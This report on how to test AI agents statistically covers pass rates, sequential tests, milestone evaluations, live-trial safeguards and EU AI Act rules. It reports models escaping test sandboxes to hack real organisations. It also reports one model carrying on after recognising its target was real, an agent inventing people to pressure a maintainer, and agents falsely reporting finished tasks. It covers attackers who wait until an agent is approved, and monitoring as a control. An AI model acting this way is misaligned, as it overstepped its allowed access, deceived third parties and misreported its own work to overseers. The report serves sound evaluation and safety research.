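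Results on the same benchmark show that testing with a single try can miss failures. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on this stricter measure.

Repeating a question is also a poor substitute for asking a new one. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly four times in a row. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91%. The model evidently failed the same few questions nearly every time. If the refund agent behaves the same way, running 300 messages 1,000 times each is closer to 300 tests than to 300,000.

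### Results that settle nothing

Even for common failures, a few hundred runs are often too few to tell whether an agent passes or fails. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents after a change, therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the tester needs more runs.

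In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The range is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 95% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. The lower end rises just above 85% only at 200 runs. A team that could only pass or fail the agent would probably have passed it after 50 runs, because 90% is above the threshold.

Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing to save runs. After each run, the tester compares how well the results so far fit two hypotheses, such as a success rate of 90% and one of 80%. The test stops as soon as the evidence for one of them reaches a preset level. In this example, an agent whose true success rate is 90% needs about 52 runs on average instead of about 109. The method also accounts for the tester's repeated looks at the results, which the shop failed to do when it extended its test after an error.

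Sequential testing still requires 300,000 clean runs to approve an agent, because any rule that accepted fewer would approve an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit more than 5% of the time. For rare errors, the advantage of sequential testing is that it rejects bad agents early. An agent that makes a serious error once every 1,000 runs on average will almost certainly make one within the first 5,000.

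Small differences between agents are hard to establish too. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent should do after a failure partway through a task, such as retrying or handing over to another agent. They ran simulations with known success rates to see how often a statistical test could certify the best option. With a 40-point gap in success rates and 128 runs per option, the test certified the best option 97.9% of the time. With a 6-point gap, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per option.

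Part of the difficulty is that their test uses a very cautious bound. With the more usual formula in *AgentAssay*, a shop could detect a drop from 90% to 84% about four times in five by running each version just under 400 times. A shop can manage that many runs, but not the number needed to detect a difference of one percentage point. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers a simulated robot task with a failure rate of 45%. Ruling out a rise of one point would take about 22,900 trials on average, and the study had allotted 40.

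### An attacker who waits for approval

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same after the test. Singh's main result concerns an attacker who violates this assumption. The attacker has lasting access to something that influences the agent but waits until the agent is approved to use it, so the test results are exactly those of an agent that nobody is attacking. A stricter pass mark would not help, because the test contains no sign of the attack.

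Suppose that approval lets the agent handle *H* more cases without inspection, and that the attack raises the rate of harm from *p* to *v*. If the test approves an unattacked agent with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − γ)

For the shop, *H* might be 20,000 claims in the first month. If the attack causes a wrong payment in 1% of claims and good agents pass nine times in ten, the expected number of extra wrong payments is about 180. The formula doesn't include the length of the test, so 300,000 clean runs don't change the result.

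Singh checked this with agents doing simulated banking tasks. The agents passed the assessment in all 48 trials. Afterwards, they violated a security goal in 96 of the 192 tasks where they were attacked and in none of the 191 tasks without an attack.

The result depends on the attacker keeping access, being able to tell or guess when approval has come, and facing no further inspection. The shop has the most control over inspection. When Singh added a monitor that could permanently stop the agent, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew how the monitor worked. The monitor never stopped an unattacked agent in 48 trials. Some of the improvement came from agents doing less work, since they completed only about half of their tasks before the monitor stopped them.

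A test with no failures is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about patient fraudsters or a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

### Testing the parts separately

Few organizations can collect 300,000 failure-free runs, so testers look for methods that need fewer, and each method adds an assumption. These methods reduce the number of runs most for harms that require several events, because testers can estimate the probability of each event separately and multiply the results.

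*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for tasks that are dangerous if the agent succeeds, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state just before each one. A test is clean if the agent fails to pass the milestone.

Their example uses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten tests at each of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The calculation runs as follows:

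1. The worst case is that all four milestones are equally hard. If the agent's chance of passing each is *p*, the chance of 40 clean tests is (1 − *p*)^40. This equals 2.5% when *p* is about 8.8%.
2. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.
3. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four in a row. In *B* attempts, such a streak can start in *B* − 3 places, so the total chance is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
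4. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes among all its attempts. The chance is about 0.8% with 10 attempts and 1.2% with 11, so the limit is 10.

A computer-assisted calculation raises the 169 to 185 but leaves the 10 unchanged. The same 40 tests support very different claims, depending on how much of the agent's progress a failure erases. An agent that can save files will usually keep some of its progress, so the lower figure, 10, is safer to use.

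Evaluators would need about 61,000 attempts at the whole task, all unsuccessful, to show that the success rate is below 1 in 16,600. With short tests, they need 40.

In return, they have to assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They must also assume that its chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. It fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared states are harder than the ones it reaches by itself.

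Multiplying pass rates also fails if the milestones share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of trials the agent finds a trick that gets it past every milestone, and that in the rest it passes none. Its chance of passing two milestones is then 8.8%, but multiplication gives 0.8%. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task, which is some evidence that such problems occur in practice.

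The shop can use the same method if a wrong payment requires two failures: the agent proposes it, and a separate identity check lets it through. If these failures are independent, about 475 clean tests of each, or 950 in total, are enough to show that wrong payments happen less than once in 100,000 claims. But one convincing forged email may cause both failures. If the shop doesn't assume independence, the same 950 tests show only that wrong payments happen less than about once in 315 claims.

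Testing each step separately saves no work when a single mistake is enough to cause the harm. Without the identity check, an error at any of a refund's six steps could send money to the wrong person. The shop would then need to test every step 300,000 times without a failure, which is as much work as testing 300,000 complete refunds.

### Stress tests, earlier evidence and limits on damage

A shop can also concentrate its tests on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves two customers with the same name, and the agent makes serious errors only on those claims. An error rate of 1 in 100 on those claims is then low enough, because it amounts to 1 in 100,000 overall. The shop can show it by testing 300 such claims and finding no serious errors.

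This assumes that the shop knows how common such claims are and that the agent makes practically no serious errors on the rest. Confirming the second point by testing would take about 300,000 ordinary runs, so the saving depends on an assumption that the shop hasn't tested. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to doubt it. They argue that software usually fails because of particular, unobvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress is too high. Agents that read free text probably have more such combinations. Stress tests are therefore a good way to find errors, but passing them is weak evidence that none remain.

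Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new runs needed. If the previous version of the agent had 200,000 clean runs and the shop counts them in full, it needs only 100,000 more. If it counts each as half a run, it needs 200,000 more. Bhardwaj describes a Bayesian version of this idea, in which the tester states beforehand which success rates are plausible and updates that judgement with each result. How much the earlier runs should count depends on how similar the two versions are, which is hard to know when a supplier has replaced the model.

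Good engineering practice is a weaker kind of earlier evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They had concluded in 1993 that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but that these are often still far weaker than the most critical systems need.

Limiting the damage from each failure reduces the number of runs needed, because the shop can tolerate a higher failure rate. If no wrong payment can exceed $200, the shop may accept one in every 1,000 claims. At 20,000 claims a month, that would cost at most about $4,000 a month. The shop needs only 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. It could collect them in less than a week at full volume, or in seven or eight months if the agent handled one claim in fifty.

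This method also assumes that the payment software enforces the limit and that losing money is the only possible harm. The first assumption is easier to check than any of those behind the other methods, because the shop can test the limit directly. The second is false if the agent can disclose a home address. For that harm, the shop needs either the large trial of 300,000 runs or a different design, such as one that gives the agent no access to addresses.

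## Containment, consent and stopping rules in live tests

Tests can do more harm as they come closer to real use. A trial large enough to reveal rare errors also gives the agent many chances to make them. If the refund agent pays the wrong person once in 500 claims, a trial of 3,000 claims will produce about six such payments.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had got into a real organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability, although these tests should not have involved the public.

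### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on July 21. It had been measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work so that the test would show the models' full ability. Network restrictions were meant to limit the models to an internal service for installing software, but the models got from there to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

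According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its messaging platform. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and used four accounts that belonged to people on other services. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. When it tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, it now always requires monitoring of their written reasoning.

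One OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

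The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The tests were meant to show what safeguards the models would need before release. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

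In one case the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful program that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company the model had never encountered. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

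The same fault at Irregular affected three other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's data, paused the tests and added safeguards. OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers.

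Meta confirmed a day later that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a security test, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta did not identify the company and said it was investigating. Irregular promised to publish a paper on how to contain such tests.

Google followed on September 18, four months after Gemini entered the systems of three companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google contacted the companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular had told the developers about the problem in late July. Google says the incidents did no damage and were not a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

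Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures about its environments to a single test scenario, so they are better evidence of one bad setup than of four independent failures. But all four developers relied on that setup, and none noticed the open connection before the tests began.

Gemini and the newest of the three Claude models stopped once they had evidence that their targets were real. The oldest Claude model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which is fair for the models that believed their instructions but less convincing for Opus 4.7. The distinction makes little difference to the affected companies, since even the models that stopped had already broken in.

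### When the tester leaves the door open

Those connections were accidental, but the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The result is the clearest example of realism conflicting with safety.

The institute ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The rates are hard to compare because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

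In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

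The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and shut everything down within about an hour. The institute's instructions had listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet. The institute now has to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

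Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports that Irregular still argues that testers need internet access to measure hacking ability fully. This is true of some abilities, but access can be partial. An agent that needs to download a tool doesn't need permission to open accounts or write to strangers, and the institute already used such fine-grained controls in its other tests. With those controls, the institute might never have learned that an agent would deceive a volunteer to finish a task. This was an important discovery, but the volunteer had not agreed to take part in the test.

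Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, says in 杨's article *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构* that there may also be victims whom nobody has identified. This is plausible because the organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the intrusions only from Anthropic.

### Participants, customers and strangers

A live test needs different protections for participants who have agreed to it, customers who may not know about it, and strangers whom the agent might contact or harm.

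The shop's participants would be customers who read a notice and chose to let the agent handle their claim. They could weigh the risk and leave. If the shop sent one customer claim in fifty to the agent without saying so, those customers would have no such choice, but the shop would know who they were and could warn or repay them. A stranger might be someone whose name and order number a fraudster has used. The shop can't ask for her consent because it doesn't know beforehand who she will be, so only limits on what the agent can do will protect her.

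The victims in the 2026 incidents were nearly all strangers. Consent forms would have helped none of them.

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich shows why the user's consent is not enough. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of about four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics of the person being answered. Its instructions falsely stated that these people had given informed consent.

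The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

The researchers were the users of these agents, in that they set the agents' goals, and they had agreed to the test, but the people the agents tried to persuade had not. Even if everyone who posted an opinion had consented, that would not have covered the other members who read an invented story of rape and may have believed it.

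The researchers argued that they couldn't have run the experiment with disclosure, because people respond differently when they know they are talking to an AI. That is a real problem, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to receive some AI-written replies without knowing which ones. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

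### The EU's rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act sets separate conditions for real-world tests. Article 57 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where a developer works for a limited time under a plan agreed in advance with the authority. If the tests involve real people, Article 58 requires the developer and the authority to agree on specific safeguards. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk and no way to reduce it. A developer that follows the plan in good faith faces no fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties.

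Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data inside a regulatory sandbox for certain projects of substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. An agent that pays refunds for a shop would be very unlikely to qualify.

Articles 60 and 61 cover tests outside a regulatory sandbox. Their main conditions are these:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Plan | The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and registers the test |
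| Approval | The authority has to approve the test, but silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Time limit | The test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why |
| Informed consent | Subjects agree beforehand, after learning the purpose, the duration and their rights, and may leave at any time without giving a reason |
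| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Incidents | The provider reports serious incidents and either reduces the risk immediately or suspends the test |

Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat their purpose, provided that the test does not harm the subjects.

The time limit restricts what a test can show. If the test included one claim in fifty, the shop would need the extension to collect even 3,000 claims, and collecting 300,000 would take more than a year even if the test included every claim.

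The rules on consent and reversibility are also better suited to software that advises people than to agents that act. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so the consent rule doesn't obviously protect a stranger who receives an agent's email. The authority can require a provider to reverse a loan decision, but nobody can undo an agent's disclosure of an address. On a cautious reading, an agent can meet the reversibility condition only if software blocks all its irreversible actions during the test.

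Article 60 doesn't apply to the refund agent. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing their creditworthiness, and Article 60 would apply. For refunds alone, the shop could apply to join a regulatory sandbox or run its own trial without approval. In its own trial, the shop would still have to follow data protection and consumer law, and customers would have to know they were dealing with an AI.

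The Digital Omnibus, which was politically agreed in May 2026 and amended the Act in July, moved governments' deadline for opening their first regulatory sandboxes from August 2, 2026, to August 2, 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus had also called for an EU-level regulatory sandbox run by its AI Office, and for extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Neither change would bring an ordinary refund agent under Article 60.

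The Act is less clear about laboratory tests that reach the outside world by accident. It exempts testing before release, except for real-world testing, which it defines as deliberate. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's view that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of training until a model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over unreleased models, because the Act regulates products on the market. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another test escape, in May. The Commission evidently believes that some duties apply during testing, but it has yet to show what it can do when a developer ignores them.

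### What regulatory sandboxes still lack

Researchers who studied the EU's regulatory sandboxes in 2025 found gaps in staffing, coordination and testing tools. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that member states will struggle to build the expertise to run them. If each country interprets the Act differently, developers may also seek out the most lenient authority. Participation is voluntary, and Ahern doubts that enough companies will join. The Act gives them a limited reward for doing so. Authorities must take a report from the sandbox into account, but the report doesn't establish that the system complies with the law.

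Buscemi and colleagues looked at the technical side in *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025). They found that assessment methods were fragmented, tests lacked common standards, and developers and regulators exchanged too little feedback. Their remedy is open-source software with a shared library of tests. An authority picks the tests that suit a system, and the software builds an environment to run them in and displays the results.

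Authorities could use such a library instead of each inventing their own tests, and two countries could at least run the same ones. It would be most useful before a trial with real customers. The software can check whether the refund agent obeys its $200 limit, but people still have to decide how many wrong payments should end the trial and who pays the victims.

### Safeguards for the refund agent

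Suppose the shop wants to support an error rate below one in 1,000 for payments to the wrong person. It sends one claim in twenty to the agent, or 1,000 a month, for three months. The figures below are placeholders, but each safeguard makes the trial less realistic in its own way:

| Safeguard | Rule in the trial | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps | The payment software allows $200 per refund and $3,000 a day in total | Some correct refunds have to wait on busy days, and large frauds cannot develop |
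| Reversible actions | Refunds wait 24 hours, the agent sees no home addresses, and it can write only to the email address on the customer's account | Customers wait longer, and the shop doesn't learn whether the agent would protect addresses |
| Compensation fund | Anyone harmed can claim, whether or not they are a customer | Publicity may attract false claims |
| A person who can stop the trial | Someone who doesn't answer to the sales manager is on duty whenever the agent runs | The agent gets closer attention than it would after release |
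| Stopping rule | The shop writes down the limits before the trial and gives a copy to an outsider | A trial that ends early reveals little about rare or slow harms |

The daily cap has to be high enough for ordinary business. The agent would handle about 33 claims a day, so if the average refund is $60, it would pay out about $2,000 a day. A cap of $2,000 would delay refunds on roughly every second day, and customers would complain about delays caused by the cap rather than the agent.

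The most the shop can lose is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices a problem. Using a program independent of the agent to compare payments with orders every night keeps the loss to about $3,000. If nobody notices until a customer calls a month later about a card statement, the loss could reach $90,000.

Most wrong payments cost the shop money, but the fund is for other people's losses, such as the time and expense of dealing with a stolen identity. It should pay promptly, without requiring victims to prove how the agent failed. A fund that waits for victims to apply would miss people who don't know they have been harmed, like the organisations that Anthropic had to inform. The shop should therefore check a random sample of claims itself and contact anyone affected.

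The person on duty should not have to prove that something is wrong before stopping the agent. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A refund takes seconds, so the shop should pause the agent automatically and let the person restart it. If the person catches a wrong payment during the 24-hour wait, the shop has to count it as the agent's error. Otherwise the trial would make the agent look safer than it will be once people watch it less closely.

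### When to stop

A simple stopping rule for severe harm is to end the trial after the first payment to the wrong person or the first disclosure of someone's private data. The shop planned for 3,000 claims without a wrong payment, so after one wrong payment it can no longer reach that goal, and continuing would only expose more people to risk.

Complaints need a different rule, because even good staff receive some. Suppose employees find that 2% of complaints about claims handled by staff are justified, measured as a share of all claims, and the shop is unwilling to accept 4% from the agent. It can use sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, to compare these two rates. It stops the trial when the results fit 4% at least 19 times better than 2%, and accepts the agent on this measure when they fit 2% at least 19 times better. This produces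 limits that the shop can print before it starts:

| Claims so far | Accept on complaints | Keep testing | Stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 or fewer | 2–9 | 10 or more |
| 500 | 10 or fewer | 11–18 | 19 or more |
| 1,000 | 24 or fewer | 25–33 | 34 or more |

The shop has about a 5% chance of accepting an agent with a true complaint rate of 4%, and the same chance of stopping one with a rate of 2%. At either rate, it would need roughly 400 claims on average to decide. An agent that passes the complaint test continues to 3,000 claims because the shop still has to measure wrong payments.

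Customers take time to complain, so the shop should wait two weeks after the agent settles a claim before counting it under the complaints rule. The agent will handle about 500 more claims in that time, so the rule is a poor defence against sudden harm. The caps and the nightly check have to contain that harm.

### Consent and what it changes

The shop should tell customers that an AI agent will handle their claim as part of a trial, how long the trial lasts and how they can choose an employee instead without waiting longer. It can then randomly assign consenting customers to the agent or to an employee. The comparison is fair for those customers but doesn't extend to the ones who refused. If people with complicated claims tend to ask for an employee, the agent will get easier cases.

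Asking customers for consent can also reveal the trial to the model. The shop can keep the consent notice out of the agent's instructions, but a customer may write "I agreed to your AI trial, so where is my money?" The shop should mark such conversations and check whether the agent behaves differently in them.

Most of these losses of realism disappear if the shop keeps the safeguards after release. The trial then tests the agent as customers will meet it, with the caps, the delay and the choice of an employee in place. A safety claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence, so three good months without access to addresses don't support a safety claim about an agent that can see them. If the shop later wants to show the agent addresses or raise the daily cap, it has to test that change first.

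## Trials so far and the resources a full-scale trial would need

In the autumn of 2024, NIST began the clearest public attempt at a tiered evaluation, the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The pilot's field test was smaller than even a trial of 3,000 refund claims would be.

### NIST's pilot with three levels of testing

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which NIST tested seven AI applications, submitted by five organisations, at three levels. In model testing, one engineer usually ran a short script of prompts to check that the application worked as claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday purpose.

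All the applications were chatbots for at least one of three tasks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, chose harmless tasks to stand in for risks that NIST could not test directly, such as the release of private data:

| Task | What the chatbot should do | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a given episode | Release of private or dangerous information |
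| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit a person's diet and allergies | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using only true facts | Confident false statements |

A chatbot could not pass TV Spoilers by keeping quiet, because refusing to discuss an episode before the cutoff also counted as a failure.

NIST (2025) asked field testers to imagine a need, such as a meal that suited their diet, and to chat with a chatbot until they had the information they wanted. The testers then rated the chatbot and said how likely they were to cook the meal, so the pilot recorded their intentions but not whether they acted on them. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three levels.

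When NIST announced the programme, it expected that field testing "may entail several thousands of human participants" (*AI Evaluations*, 2024), but it planned a much smaller pilot. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the example scores NIST published for three of the applications draw on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and on annotations of 196 sessions. Nineteen field testers are too few to reveal an uncommon harm. If none of them suffers a particular harm, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it affects no more than about one person in seven.

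Finding attackers was easier. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled when the nonprofit Humane Intelligence opened the red teaming to any adult living in the United States. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for a second exercise at a security conference. Humane Intelligence also ran a red-teaming challenge with a Singaporean government agency across nine countries and languages. Recruiting large groups at several sites is therefore possible, but these people had joined a contest, and thousands of people may be less keen to do ordinary tasks such as planning a meal or asking for a refund.

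### How the scores add up and why they disagree

NIST combined its results in a "measurement tree". At the bottom are single answers and labels, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means riskier. Each level above summarises the one below. For the meal planner, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In model testing, annotators' labels on five questions gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. The mean is 6.30.
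2. In red teaming, the annotators' labels gave 3.74 and the red teamers' own answers gave 3.05. The mean is 3.39.
3. In field testing, the annotators' labels gave 3.56 and the field testers' answers gave 2.03. The mean is 2.80.
4. The overall score is the highest of the three, 6.30.

The other two applications produced different patterns:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
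|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against ranking the applications, since each had a different task. But scores also differ between levels within each row, and the worst score comes from a different level each time. The trip planner would have seemed nearly faultless from the scripted prompts alone, and the field test alone would have given little reason to worry about the meal planner.

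Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the meal planner's scores. Field testers may have missed errors that annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real use.

The first explanation is unlikely to account for most of the gap. The annotators answered the same five questions about the field-test dialogues, which real users had produced, and found much less wrong with them than with the scripted ones. The mean for the field-test dialogues was only 2.84. The script is a more likely cause. Its eight prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for the food to be as raw as possible.

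Taking the maximum prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. But it also means the smallest sample can determine the score, as those eight prompts did for the meal planner, which would have scored 4.16 if the three levels had been averaged. A regime that uses the maximum should therefore set a minimum number of runs for each level.

### What the pilot left out

The pilot tried out the tests of a tiered regime but did not use the results to decide which applications could advance. Every application had to take part at all three levels, however it performed. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST sets no pass marks in its evaluations, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore had no consequence,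 though in a real regime it might have kept the application away from the public.

NIST also did not test agents that take actions, because submissions had to be text dialogues. A developer could use an agent behind the chat window, but the field tester saw only its replies, and the pilot included no tasks such as ordering groceries or booking tickets. It therefore did not test for wrong payments, misuse of tools or irreversible actions. The refund agent could have entered the pilot only as a chatbot that explains the returns policy.

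Eighteen months passed between the first version of the pilot plan, in May 2024, and the report, in November 2025. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation and may help others run one faster.

### A plan for panels of thousands

In *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both helped design ARIA, propose a larger successor called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Sponsors would fund trials of commercial AI systems, and panels of thousands of people would use the systems remotely for realistic tasks.

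The panellists would record where they got confused, when they gave up and how they worked around a bad answer. Software would log whether they ignored or overrode the AI. A script would run the same scenarios without people. Human raters and a language model, rather than the panellists, would then score both sets of runs with the same criteria. With this design, NIST could have learned whether the meal planner's problem lay in the application or in the script.

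All of this is a proposed design, and the paper's worked example, about a transport company, is hypothetical. The panellists would do stand-in tasks that cannot hurt them, but a panellist who pretends to return a kettle has no money at stake and may accept a refusal that would infuriate a real customer.

Even a panel of thousands could be too small to show that a failure is very rare. Suppose 3,000 panellists each bring 100 claims to the refund agent. If the correlation between one person's runs is 0.01, these 300,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 151,000 independent ones. If no run failed, the trial would support a failure rate below 1 in 50,000, which is twice the limit the shop wants. FRAME would not identify individual participants, so it would need at least a pseudonym for each one to correct for this correlation.

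### Agents with real money and real accounts

Two live trials tested what ARIA left out. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees. It lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up. It also claimed for a while to be a person who could deliver goods himself.

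The discounts are the most relevant result for the refund agent, because customers got them through ordinary conversation, without technical skill. But the trial had one agent, one shop and an unusually playful set of customers. The agent also kept notes and built on its earlier decisions, so the month is closer to one long run than to hundreds of separate ones. We can therefore use the trial to identify possible failures, but not to estimate how often they would happen.

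In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks working with the agents and attacking them. The paper describes eleven cases in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or damaged the systems they ran on. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed it had not. A shop would catch this kind of false report by checking every refund an agent says it issued against the payment log.

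These users were experts looking for problems, and the cases are a selection of what they found, so the study is best read as red teaming in a realistic setting. Neither trial was designed to estimate a failure rate or had a pass mark, and neither could have supported a decision to let an agent serve the public.

### Large automated tests

Automated tests are much larger because they need no participants. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested healthcare and finance agents with ProofAgent Harness, a program from the company he works for. He tested 12 configurations, combining the two fields with three models and two setups, one with vague instructions and weak controls and the other with detailed instructions and stronger controls. The tests comprised 1,000 sessions with 10,000 turns in total.

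The agents failed in 41.79% of turns. This rate is a poor estimate of failures in normal use, because the program sets traps meant to cause them. A better setup cut the failure rate from 65.74% to 17.84% overall, and from about 49% to below 1% for the two stronger models. Replacing the middle model with the strongest one made almost no difference. These comparisons support testing the complete agent rather than the model alone.

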